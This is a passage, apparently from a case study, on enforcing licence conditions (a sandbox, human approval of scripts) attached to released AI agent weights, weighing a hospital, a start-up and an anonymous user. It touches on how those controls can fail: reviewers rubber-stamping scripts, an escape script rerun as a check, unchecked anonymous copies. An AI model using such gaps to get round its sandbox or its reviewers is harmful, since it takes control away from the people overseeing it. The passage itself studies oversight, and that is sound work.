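| Human approval | Fair for the records, poor for the quality of review | Poor | None |

The hospital has a legal department, a reputation to protect and a contract with the group. If staff began using the agent for routine work, many people would know, and any of them could report it. A letter from the university would probably stop this without a lawsuit. The hospital's computing staff could also rerun the escape script if the group asked.

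Human approval is harder to enforce, even at the hospital. The approval records would show if someone rushed through a day's scripts, but not if they spent five minutes on each while thinking about something else. The group could ask the hospital to plant faulty scripts to test reviewers, but the licence would have to require this from the start.

The start-up needs customers, so it will probably advertise, and its advertising could reveal that its work isn't research. The group has no contract with the start-up and only an uncertain claim over the weights, so pressure from investors and large customers may work better than a lawsuit. They often ask a young company to confirm that it has the right to use its software. The group could tell the start-up that it has no licence and offer to discuss one. But customers have little reason to ask about the sandbox or the approval step, and the group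 has no right to inspect either.

If the start-up had accepted the licence itself, its ratings would be closer to the hospital's. This is a good reason for the group to answer companies' access requests promptly, even when it refuses them, because a company that applies has at least identified itself and read the terms.

The anonymous user can ignore all three conditions with almost no risk. The group might get one copy removed from a hosting site, but it wouldn't know who had already downloaded it. This is tolerable for the data-cleaning agent, since the most likely harm is a spoiled dataset belonging to the person who ignored the advice. The hospital scheduler's mistakes could harm patients, so the difficulty of enforcement is another reason to keep its weights unpublished.

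Before the researchers send out the first copy, they should agree on who will read reports of misuse, who may write to a recipient, and when to involve the university's lawyers. They should also publish a contact address that will still work after their grant ends. A report could easily arrive three years later, when most of the six have left.
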